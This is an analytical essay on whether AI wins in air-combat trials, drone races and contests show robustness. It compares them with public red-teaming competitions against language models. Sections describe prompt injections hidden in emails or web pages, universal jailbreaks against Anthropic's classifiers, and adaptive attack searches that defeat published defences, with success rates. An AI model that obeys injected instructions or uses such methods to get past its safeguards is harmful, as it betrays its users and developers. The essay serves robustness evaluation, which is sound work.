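On the last day, Heron's program, Falco, beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 and Lockheed 16–4 to become champion. It then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. All five fights began with neither side at an advantage. Falco won 5–0, and Banger never hit it. The score alone is compatible with any win rate above about 48%, but the fights were very one-sided.

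#### Why Falco attacked head-on

Falco usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment. It sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In training, US pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other, and rules limit how close to head-on they can fire. These rules mainly prevent accidents, but keeping some distance also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

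The simulator did not enforce the training rules. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed ACE, said both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger was as free to ignore the rules as Falco, but he said years of following them had given him habits the program could exploit. The rules would not apply in a real fight, so it would be wrong to dismiss the tactic as cheating.

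How well the tactic worked is another matter, since the simulator made it easier in two ways. The first was perfect information. Falco received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, without any sensor error. The laboratory designed Banger's virtual-reality display to give him matching information, but he had to read it and react while flying. (He was spared the physical strain of hard turns, which would have made a real fight more difficult for him.)

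The second was the gun, which instantly damaged an opponent inside its cone, whereas real bullets take time to arrive and spread out on the way. The cone also meant that Heron did not have to teach Falco when to pull the trigger. If each aircraft flies at 500 miles per hour, a head-on pass takes them through the scoring zone in about 1.7 seconds, so a slight advantage in aim can decide the fight. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, said that Heron won many of its fights against Lockheed by keeping its opponent in the cone for fractions of a second longer.

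Faster reactions explain Falco's win less convincingly than better aim does. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* credits the program with adjustments on a "nanosecond level", but Falco updated its controls only about ten times a second. Lockheed's program did so 50 times a second and lost. Bell thought the slower rate helped because it made Falco fly more smoothly.

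#### What Falco's record against other programs adds

Falco trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents. Aviation Week reports that this amounted to 30 years of flying experience and at least four billion training examples. Thirty years is only about 950 million seconds, so each example must be a moment of flight rather than a whole dogfight.

Against other programs in the final event, Falco had 213 kills and 16 deaths, winning 93% of the fights that ended in a kill. This is much more evidence than five fights with one pilot, and it covers a wider range of opponents and starting positions. But those opponents were more like Falco than like Banger, since they had the same perfect information and no habits from training rules. All the teams had also practised against the laboratory's agents.

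The 16 losses show that Falco could be beaten even in the setting it had trained for. Four of them came in its 20 championship fights against Lockheed's program. Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, so two programs of clearly different strength got the same score against pilots.

Researchers found KataGo's weaknesses by training an adversary against a frozen copy of it. None of the other programs had trained against Falco this way. Lockheed came closest, because some of its roughly 30 training opponents imitated other teams' agents. Anyone with a copy of Falco could have trained an adversary against it in the same simulator, since the fights ran faster than real time.

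#### Banger's last round

The rules gave Banger one advantage that an attacker would want: he could change his approach after every fight, while Falco could not learn during the event. He had also watched Falco's earlier matches. He began with standard manoeuvres, and told the audience between rounds that they were "not working" (quoted by Pressman (2020) in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*). He survived longer in each round.

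In the fifth fight, Banger avoided the early head-on passes with sharp changes of direction and took the fight down towards the hard deck. Bell believed Banger was trying to exploit an old weakness. In earlier trials, Heron's agents had flown below the hard deck in almost half of defensive situations. Heron had since concentrated on fixing this, and Falco stayed above the hard deck and won.

This was the closest the match came to testing robustness, and the result counts in Falco's favour. But it was only one attempt to exploit a weakness that Heron already knew about and had removed through training. With only five fights, Banger had little chance to find a new one.

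Justin Mock, who commentated for DARPA, rightly limited his conclusion to the scenario tested, saying that "in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works". According to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, DARPA also planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try to beat the programs. Repeated attempts by many pilots would have been far more informative about robustness, but DARPA does not appear to have published results from any such attempts.

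### From the simulator to a real F-16

Pope and colleagues found that their program sometimes won a simulated fight on one type of graphics processor and lost the same fight on another. The outputs differed by only about a millionth, probably because of rounding, but the differences grew over thousands of control steps. The team solved the problem by cutting off the later decimal places. A different result in one fight does not mean that the program was worse on average, but real air and sensors introduce much larger errors than rounding does.

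DARPA had planned to test the programs on small aircraft next, but skipped that stage. In December 2022, four developers flew their agents on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 the Air Force had modified for such experiments. The opponents and weapons were simulated. Ryan Hefron, who had taken over as ACE's manager, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without saying how large they were (DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023).

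In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried attacks and finally nose-to-nose encounters. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second.

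Doing this safely was impressive, but the fight was more restricted than the simulated one. In simulation, Falco had come within 100 feet of other aircraft, about 20 times closer. Under the AlphaDogfight formula, an attacker at 2,000 feet does damage at half the rate of one at 1,000 feet. An agent that has to keep its distance therefore can't rely on the close head-on attack that beat Banger, so his 5–0 loss is weak evidence of how such an agent would perform.

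#### How the team enforced safety limits

The agents that won in simulation had not learned to avoid overstressing the aircraft. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they had not learned the rules of combat training either. Before the live flights, the developers trained the agents to respect these limits and avoid collisions, then checked their behaviour in simulation. Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off at any time.

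They never had to intervene, either in the dogfights or in the flights leading up to them. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. By the same method used for match scores, 21 flights without an intervention are compatible with needing one on up to 16% of flights. This estimate assumes that the agents stayed the same, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period.

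James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, said there was no established way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. A clean record in a few supervised flights cannot substitute for one, but it makes more ambitious testing easier to justify.

In September 2024, the school helped to test a separate safety system by having a pilot deliberately try to break its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the system, called Guardrails, in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. It constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a safe backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

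command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during the backup manoeuvre, and β sets how sharply the system takes over as that margin shrinks. Far from a limit, h is large and λ is close to 0, so the pilot has nearly full control. At the limit, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the aircraft follows only the backup command.

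The pilot tried to climb through a 22,700-foot ceiling and dive through an 18,700-foot floor, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them. He also pulled hard on the stick to exceed a 4 g limit. The measured force went over by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond. The researchers counted all 14 tests over five flights as successes.

This was a more direct search for failures than the dogfights, and it produced good evidence that the system can withstand a pilot's dangerous commands. The system's mathematical guarantee depends on a simplified aircraft model that leaves out wind. Guardrails also protects only against breaking specified limits, so an enemy could still outmanoeuvre a combat agent that never flew too low or turned too hard.

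#### Who won?

The Air Force and DARPA did not release the score of the 2023 dogfights, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said of DARPA's tests of crewed against uncrewed fighters that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". After riding in the X-62A in May 2024, he called its contest with a very experienced pilot "roughly an even fight", as DefenseScoop reports.

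These remarks can both be true, because the agents, pilots and starting positions may all have differed. Kendall's qualification about the structure of the test matters for the same reason. Without knowing the starting positions, the rules and the number of fights, nobody outside the programme can estimate the agent's strength from either remark.

A reasonable argument for secrecy is that a detailed list of an agent's losses would help an enemy look for weaknesses. But secrecy also means the public knows very little about how well the X-62A fought a piloted F-16, beyond the fact that it did so safely.

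### The programme's own aim

Hefron told reporters that the test was meant to show that the team could "safely test these AI agents" in air combat, and that asking who won missed much of the point (quoted by Defense One, 2024). ACE chose dogfighting because it is dangerous and difficult, so a pilot who trusts an AI to dogfight may trust it with other tasks. The eventual goal is for the AI to fly the aircraft while the pilot manages the wider battle.

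Javorsek had set a similarly modest standard for AlphaDogfight, saying he would count it a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots. ACE also tried to measure trust directly. Test pilots flew in training jets with sensors that recorded their physical responses, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the AI while working on other tasks.

A pilot who will share the sky with an AI needs to know that it keeps its distance and does what they expect. Agreed manoeuvres and a cooperative opponent are appropriate for testing this, and the 2023 flights were good evidence that it does. The flights also showed that engineers could change the software and safely fly a new version soon afterwards.

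However, a dramatic win can create more trust than it justifies. In a 2021 presentation, *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek listed as "not debatable" that pilots without AI would lose to an enemy with AI assistance. He may be right, but AlphaDogfight did not test this, because no AI-assisted pilot took part. Banger fought a program with perfect information in a simulator. On the day of the match, Javorsek had said the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers".

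### Drone racing: the same step with published results

Drone racing shows more clearly what happens when a program leaves the simulator, because researchers have published wins, losses and crashes. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, Nature, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich. Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a seven-gate course, after the pilots had a week to practise on it.

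Swift used only its onboard camera and motion sensors, while the human pilots steered by video from their own drones. Its developers trained it in simulation, then flew it on the real course and recorded how its movements and its estimates of its position differed from the simulator's predictions. They added these errors to the simulator and trained Swift further. This made the simulator more realistic, but only for one drone on one course.

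| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Swift's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 10 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, beating the best human time by about half a second. Its 60% win rate has a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 79%, so the races do not establish that it would beat these pilots more than half the time. Still, they show that a program trained mostly in simulation could compete with champions in the real world.

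In its ten losses, Swift hit a gate four times, collided with its opponent four times, and was slower only twice. It was therefore usually fast enough to win if it stayed in the air. Kaufmann and colleagues note that human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on if their drone still works, whereas Swift had not learned to recover from a crash.

Swift also depended on the course looking as it had when the developers collected their data. A change in lighting, for instance, could make it misjudge where the gates were. The human pilots coped with such changes much better. The races took place in the conditions Swift had been prepared for, so its win rate does not reflect this weakness.

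Swift did not take its opponent into account. It flew as fast as it could whether it was ahead or behind, while a human pilot with a comfortable lead could slow down and take fewer risks. Someone trying to exploit Swift might have blocked its path or tried to cause a collision, but the champions were there to race. Deliberate collisions would be a poor test of Swift's flying, though, for the same reason that Gleave and colleagues avoided driving tasks.

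In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology won a race in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones and human pilots. It beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout tournament, using a single forward-facing camera and reaching nearly 96 kilometres per hour. The organisers provided the drone and the course, so its developers had less control over the conditions than Swift's had in Zurich. The win is therefore better evidence that such systems can work outside their developers' laboratory.

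The drone knockout is not better evidence of a high win rate, because a knockout involves few races and its winner necessarily finishes with no losses that count. It also didn't test robustness to an opponent, because a drone racer mostly has to fly a known course quickly and only occasionally has to avoid the other drone. In a dogfight, the opponent's movements determine nearly everything the aircraft has to do.

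### Later trials and real combat

Even a perfect simulation of a one-on-one gunfight would leave out most modern air combat. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that combat beyond visual range, with missiles and long-range sensors, has gradually become the main type. In such combat, a pilot may have to decide how to interpret a faint signal, whether to reveal their own position, and which of several aircraft to deal with first.

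Trials have begun to move in this direction:

| Trial | Opponent or target | What it added | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Pilot in a simulator | A human opponent | AI won 5–0 |
| X-62A, 2022 | Simulated aircraft | A real aircraft under AI control | No score |
| X-62A, 2023 | Piloted F-16 | A real opponent at close range | Score withheld |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Piloted Gripen D | Combat beyond visual range | No score |
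| X-62A, 2026 | T-38 training jet | Data from an infrared sensor | 27 intercepts in eight flights |

The German company Helsing and the Swedish aircraft maker Saab ran the 2025 trial. Helsing's agent, Centaur, flew a Gripen E fighter on three flights in May and June, with a safety pilot on board. Centaur manoeuvred for position beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, Saab used a real Gripen D as the opponent, varied the starting distances and speeds, and at times cut off the data the Gripen E normally received from outside. These variations make the trial more informative than repeating one set-up, but Saab's announcement gave no win rate.

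The X-62A's 2026 flights addressed a different limitation, the lack of real-world sensors in earlier tests. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* had listed this limitation in May 2025, along with the lack of contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. A year later, the aircraft was using an infrared pod, which detects heat, to find its targets. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts, and *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target as a T-38.

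This is progress on the sensor problem, because the agent had to work with imperfect measurements. But an intercept only requires the aircraft to get into position, so a count of completed intercepts does not show how the agent would do against a target that fought back or tried to deceive the sensor.

In July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, under human supervision. More test aircraft should make larger trials easier to run. Mock dogfights within visual range are now routine for AI, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes combat beyond visual range as DARPA's next step.

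### From a test pilot to an enemy

A test pilot and an enemy may fly the same aircraft equally well and still present an AI agent with very different problems. The test pilot follows a plan that both sides know, stops at agreed limits and wants everyone to land safely, whereas an enemy might use decoys, jam the sensors or sacrifice a cheap drone to see how the agent reacts.

People in these contests have occasionally tried to trick the AI, usually by luring it towards the ground. Banger took his last fight down towards the hard deck. Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* describes a dogfight between two small uncrewed aircraft in which the human operator dived, hoping the AI would follow and crash. The AI instead waited for the other aircraft to pull up, and won in about 90 seconds. Both programs passed these tests, but flying into the ground is such an obvious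 danger that developers would probably train against it.

Finding a less obvious weakness would be harder in the air than in Go. An enemy pilot cannot replay a fight hundreds of times, and may not survive the first failed attempt. The attacker might not have a copy of the agent or know which version an aircraft carries. Weather, fuel and sensor noise would also make an exact position hard to reproduce, although the cyclic attack on KataGo worked from many different positions.

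These obstacles would be much smaller for an enemy who obtained the software, perhaps through espionage or from a crashed aircraft. The enemy could train an adversary against it in a simulator and teach pilots the exploits it found. One exploit might work against every aircraft carrying the same agent. The attacker would also face the simulator-to-reality gap, since an exploit found in simulation might fail in flight.

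Air forces can test for this by giving their pilots a copy of the agent, plenty of simulator time and a reward for beating it. They may already do so in secret. But the published accounts of the trials from 2020 to 2026 describe no opponent, human or program, that had trained specifically to beat the agent it faced.

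## Language models: contest wins and competitions to break them

Unlike the organisers of the air combat trials, companies and governments that test language models have offered members of the public prizes for making the models fail. These competitions get less attention than the contests that language models win, but they are much better evidence about robustness.

### What a contest win can show

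Contests that involve language models differ in what other people can do to the system:

| Contest | What other people do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | Solve the same problems separately | Strength on problems of that kind |
| Forecasting | Forecast the same events separately | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
| Persuasion studies | Reply to the system, with no reward for making it fail | Influence on people who take part in good faith |
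| Competitions to break models | Try to make the system fail, for prize money | How well it resists the attacks people tried |

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC, the top university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for their systems at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

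Nobody in these contests acts against the system. The problem setters finish their work before the system starts, and they write problems to challenge students, not to expose a particular program's weaknesses. By the method used earlier for match scores, 12 out of 12 is compatible with solving as few as 74% of similar problems, and it doesn't measure performance on problems chosen to make the system fail.

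Entrants in a forecasting contest all predict the same events, so one can't make another forecast badly. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and programs (AFP covered it in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). An attacker might plant false news where a program would read it, but the contest doesn't test for this.

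Persuasion studies come closer, because a person responds to everything the system writes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, people rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

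The debaters and the AI never argued with each other, so the debaters couldn't have used any weakness they found in it. Forty-three debaters came back for coaching, in which they could talk to the AI, see its instructions and find out what it would have written in their place. They studied it to get better themselves, much as Shin studied KataGo, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

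The people the AI was trying to persuade could reply, but they gained nothing by making it fail. They were also bad at noticing errors, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied. A debating opponent could check the AI's claims and use the false ones against it, so this format may hide a weakness that a debate would expose.

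### Competitions to make models fail

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Injections are most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to send messages or spend money.

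| Competition | Target | Entrants | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public test, February 2025 | One model with added filters | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | Four entrants passed all eight questions |
| Gray Swan's agent challenge, March to April 2025 | 22 models | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 |
| Gray Swan's injection contest, late 2025 | 13 models | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 |

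*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest of these competitions. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and offered $171,800 in prizes. Entrants tried to make AI agents in 44 simulated jobs break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They didn't know which model they were attacking.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan gives a range of 1.47% to 6.49% across models and says Claude 3.7 Sonnet held up better than most. Attacks hidden in outside material worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for those typed directly to the agent. (These two figures must use a different count of attempts, because their combined average is 12.7%.)

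The low averages make the models look safer than they were, because entrants elicited every type of forbidden behaviour from every model. The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. A single attack per behaviour elicited 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

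#### The injection contests

Gray Swan's next large contest covered only prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and gave its user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and Gemini in all of them.

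For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Some of this rise came from people reusing an attack that worked, but there was no sign that successes would have stopped in a longer contest. The attackers had more information than most real attackers would have, because they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore warn against treating the percentages as real-world rates.

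The contest has since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds between January and August 2026, as well as a three-week contest with large prizes for attacking agents in the form companies sell.

#### How much repeated attempts help

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred.

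If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% (1 − 0.953^10) in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The real figure for a hundred is much lower, probably because the model resists attacks well in some scenarios and badly in others. We therefore can't predict how often a persistent attacker would succeed from the single-attempt rate alone.

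### Anthropic's public test of its filters

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the test, which used eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. The main aim was to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight.

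Over two months, 183 people had attacked an earlier version for rewards of up to $15,000, and none had found a universal jailbreak. The full paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), estimates that they spent about 4,720 hours trying. But the earlier version refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so Anthropic built one that refused fewer. In automated tests with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the new classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

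For the first five days of the public test, nobody got through all eight questions. Four entrants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it would have reported that the system had withstood the attacks. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have increased the effort people put in, so we can't tell how much of the later success came from the extra time.

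Some conditions favoured the attackers. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who kept triggering them and update the system, as Libratus's developers updated theirs overnight.

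The definition of success favoured Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison objected during the test that a jailbreak which worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's own chart supports his objection, since all 339 entrants counted in it got past the first question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests a later version of the system, also looks for universal jailbreaks. It counts an answer as a success if the answer scores at least half as high as one from an unprotected model.

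### Twelve defences that failed

Developers often test a defence against a list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) developed attacks specifically for each of 12 published defences. Most of the defences' creators had reported near-zero attack success rates, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

One of their methods was an automated search that proposed an attack, saw how the system responded and tried to improve it, up to 800 times per scenario. These are some of its results on simulated office and travel tasks:

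| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a standard attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Meta SecAlign, trained to resist injections | 73% | 5% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, which marks trusted text | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, which compares two runs | 58% | 0% | 89% |
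| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, a filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini looks perfectly safe in the third column and very unsafe in the fourth. PIGuard made attacks harder, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Repairing KataGo through nine rounds of attack also weakened its play somewhat, but by far less than PIGuard reduced the agent's task completion.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside material, so their results don't show that every possible defence would fail. In most of their scenarios, an injection can't succeed against such an agent, because nothing it reads can change what it does. But this approach suits only a limited range of tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next.

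#### People against the automated search

The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 entrants. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. People also needed fewer attempts.

This comparison favors the people, because they had many independent chances at each scenario and the search had only one run. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of breaking a system, at least one will succeed more than 99% of the time. Only three entrants tried all 29 scenarios. One succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

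The competition also shows why success rates per attempt can mislead. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. The defence probably didn't make the model so much weaker. The two groups of submissions may have come from people with different skill, or from people who had already learned what worked.

### Were more capable models more robust?

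The contest results give only weak support for the idea that more capable models are more robust. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack rate with its score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, which means more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack. With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the true relationship could be strong, absent or slightly reversed.

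The link between capability and robustness was sometimes clearer among models from the same company. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. The link often did not hold between companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that GPT-4.5 was not proportionally more robust than GPT-4o, although it was about ten times larger.

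Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its general capability. That would explain both patterns, since models from one company usually share much of their safety training.

#### The 2026 system cards

The strongest evidence of improvement comes from system cards, which are developers' reports on their tests of new models. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and other models on 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan's contests. An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The lowest rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable versions, with rates of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, in descending order of capability.

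Those attacks were a fixed list, and Anthropic itself warns that such lists can give a false sense of security. It also ran tests in which the attacker could refine its methods. The last three columns below give the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, with the models reasoning before they acted and without extra safeguards:

| Model | Fixed list, 15 attempts | Coding (of 40) | Computer use (of 14) | Browsing (of 129) |
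|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 | 7 | 81 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 | 4 | 71 |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 | 1 | 11 |

Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in every column. But Mythos 5, a larger and more capable model than Sonnet 5, failed in 71 browsing scenarios, while Sonnet 5 failed in nine. Someone who had seen only the fixed list would have expected Mythos 5 to fail in fewer scenarios than Sonnet 5.

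Extra reasoning didn't help consistently either. When Opus 4.8 reasoned first, 7.0% of coding attacks on it succeeded, compared with 17.4% when it didn't. But in browsing, 31.5% of attacks succeeded with reasoning and 17.8% without.

The coding result for Opus 5 has a more serious limitation, which is that Gray Swan's automated attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. The test is like playing a repaired KataGo against the adversary that beat the old one, so a new attack might do much better. Anthropic was still setting up the contest in which people would attack Opus 5 directly.

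With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. The Decoder reported this under the hopeful headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the usual calculation, zero failures in 129 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.8% in similar scenarios, and that limit might not hold for a new kind of attack. Schneier (2026) is more cautious in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He believes that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

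Progress at other companies is harder to judge. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave only one injection score, which covered known attacks on one type of use, and that Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Long runs of failed attacks can also make people overconfident. After an open challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed, Willison (2026) still advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a better method might succeed.

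I think the gains are real and came mostly from developers working on this problem, not from models becoming more capable. If capability were enough, Mythos 5 should not have done so much worse than Sonnet 5 at browsing.

### Where the comparison with Go holds and where it fails

Like KataGo, language models can resist familiar attacks but fail against attacks adapted to them. Meta SecAlign resisted a standard attack but not a search for attacks against it specifically, just as the repaired KataGo beat its old adversaries but not retrained ones.

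Attacks on language models often transfer well to other models, unlike the adversary that beat KataGo, which rarely beat other Go programs without further training. Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 against the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A single attack on a robust model may therefore threaten many companies' products.

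Attacks on language models are also less reliable. An attack that had beaten a model often failed when the researchers ran it again on the same model. This is less reassuring than it would be in a game, because an attacker can send the same message to thousands of agents and may need only one success. At the 0.2% single-attempt success rate that Anthropic measured for Opus 5, about two of every thousand such messages would succeed.

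Failure is also harder to define for a language model than for a Go program. The rules of Go determine who won and limit an attacker to legal moves, whereas a language model may receive almost any text, and someone has to decide whether its answer was harmful enough to count. In Anthropic's public test, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Nobody can calculate a language model's exploitability in the sense used for games, because there is no equivalent of perfect play to compare it with.

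Developers of language models can restrict what an agent is able to do, an option that KataGo's developers lack. KataGo has to choose a move in every position, and a bad choice can lose the game. A company can put filters around an agent, make it ask a person before it spends money, or not let it spend money at all. These measures can limit the damage even when an attack on the model succeeds, although they also limit what the agent can do for its user.

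## How to design a contest that tests robustness

Public contests can test robustness, but only if the organisers try hard to get the system broken. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) criticised companies that offered a prize for breaking their product and then took the lack of a winner as proof that it was secure. He called such contests "a terrible way to demonstrate security". The designers of the FEAL cipher ran one in the 1980s. Nobody won, but cryptographers repeatedly broke FEAL outside the contest.

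Schneier complained that the rules were unfair to attackers, that nobody controlled how well people searched, and that the prizes were too small to interest experts. The steps below are meant to address all three problems. They draw on the Go attacks and on published guidance for testing image classifiers, language models and military systems.

### 1. State the claim and the opponent

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends starting with a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, no experiment can contradict a claim of robustness. For example, "this Go program is robust" is too vague to test until it is narrowed to something like "no amateur with a copy of the program and two weeks to practise can win more than 5% of even games".

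A narrow claim like this takes less work to test, while a broad one is closer to what a buyer wants to know but requires testing with more kinds of attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also asks developers to name the attackers they have in mind and state their assumptions. If the organisers dismiss a loss for a reason they hadn't written down beforehand, the claim was too vague.

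### 2. Freeze and identify the system

The organisers should record the system's version, hardware, search settings and any filters, and keep them fixed so that attackers can build on what they learn and other people can check the result. Organisers can instead let the developers repair the system during the contest, as Libratus's developers did. This may be closer to how the developers will run the system in practice, but the result then applies to the program and its developers together. If they do allow repairs, the organisers should number each version and report its results separately.

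The freeze has failed if an exploit stops working overnight and nobody can say what changed. Systems should also enter at the same time. OpenAI's o3 joined Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* says this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

### 3. Set the attackers' access

| Access | What attackers can do | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
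| None | Meet the system only in the contest | Shows how it handles strangers | Leaves little chance to find a weakness |
| Play only | Practise against it and see its moves | Matches what most users can do | Makes the search slow |
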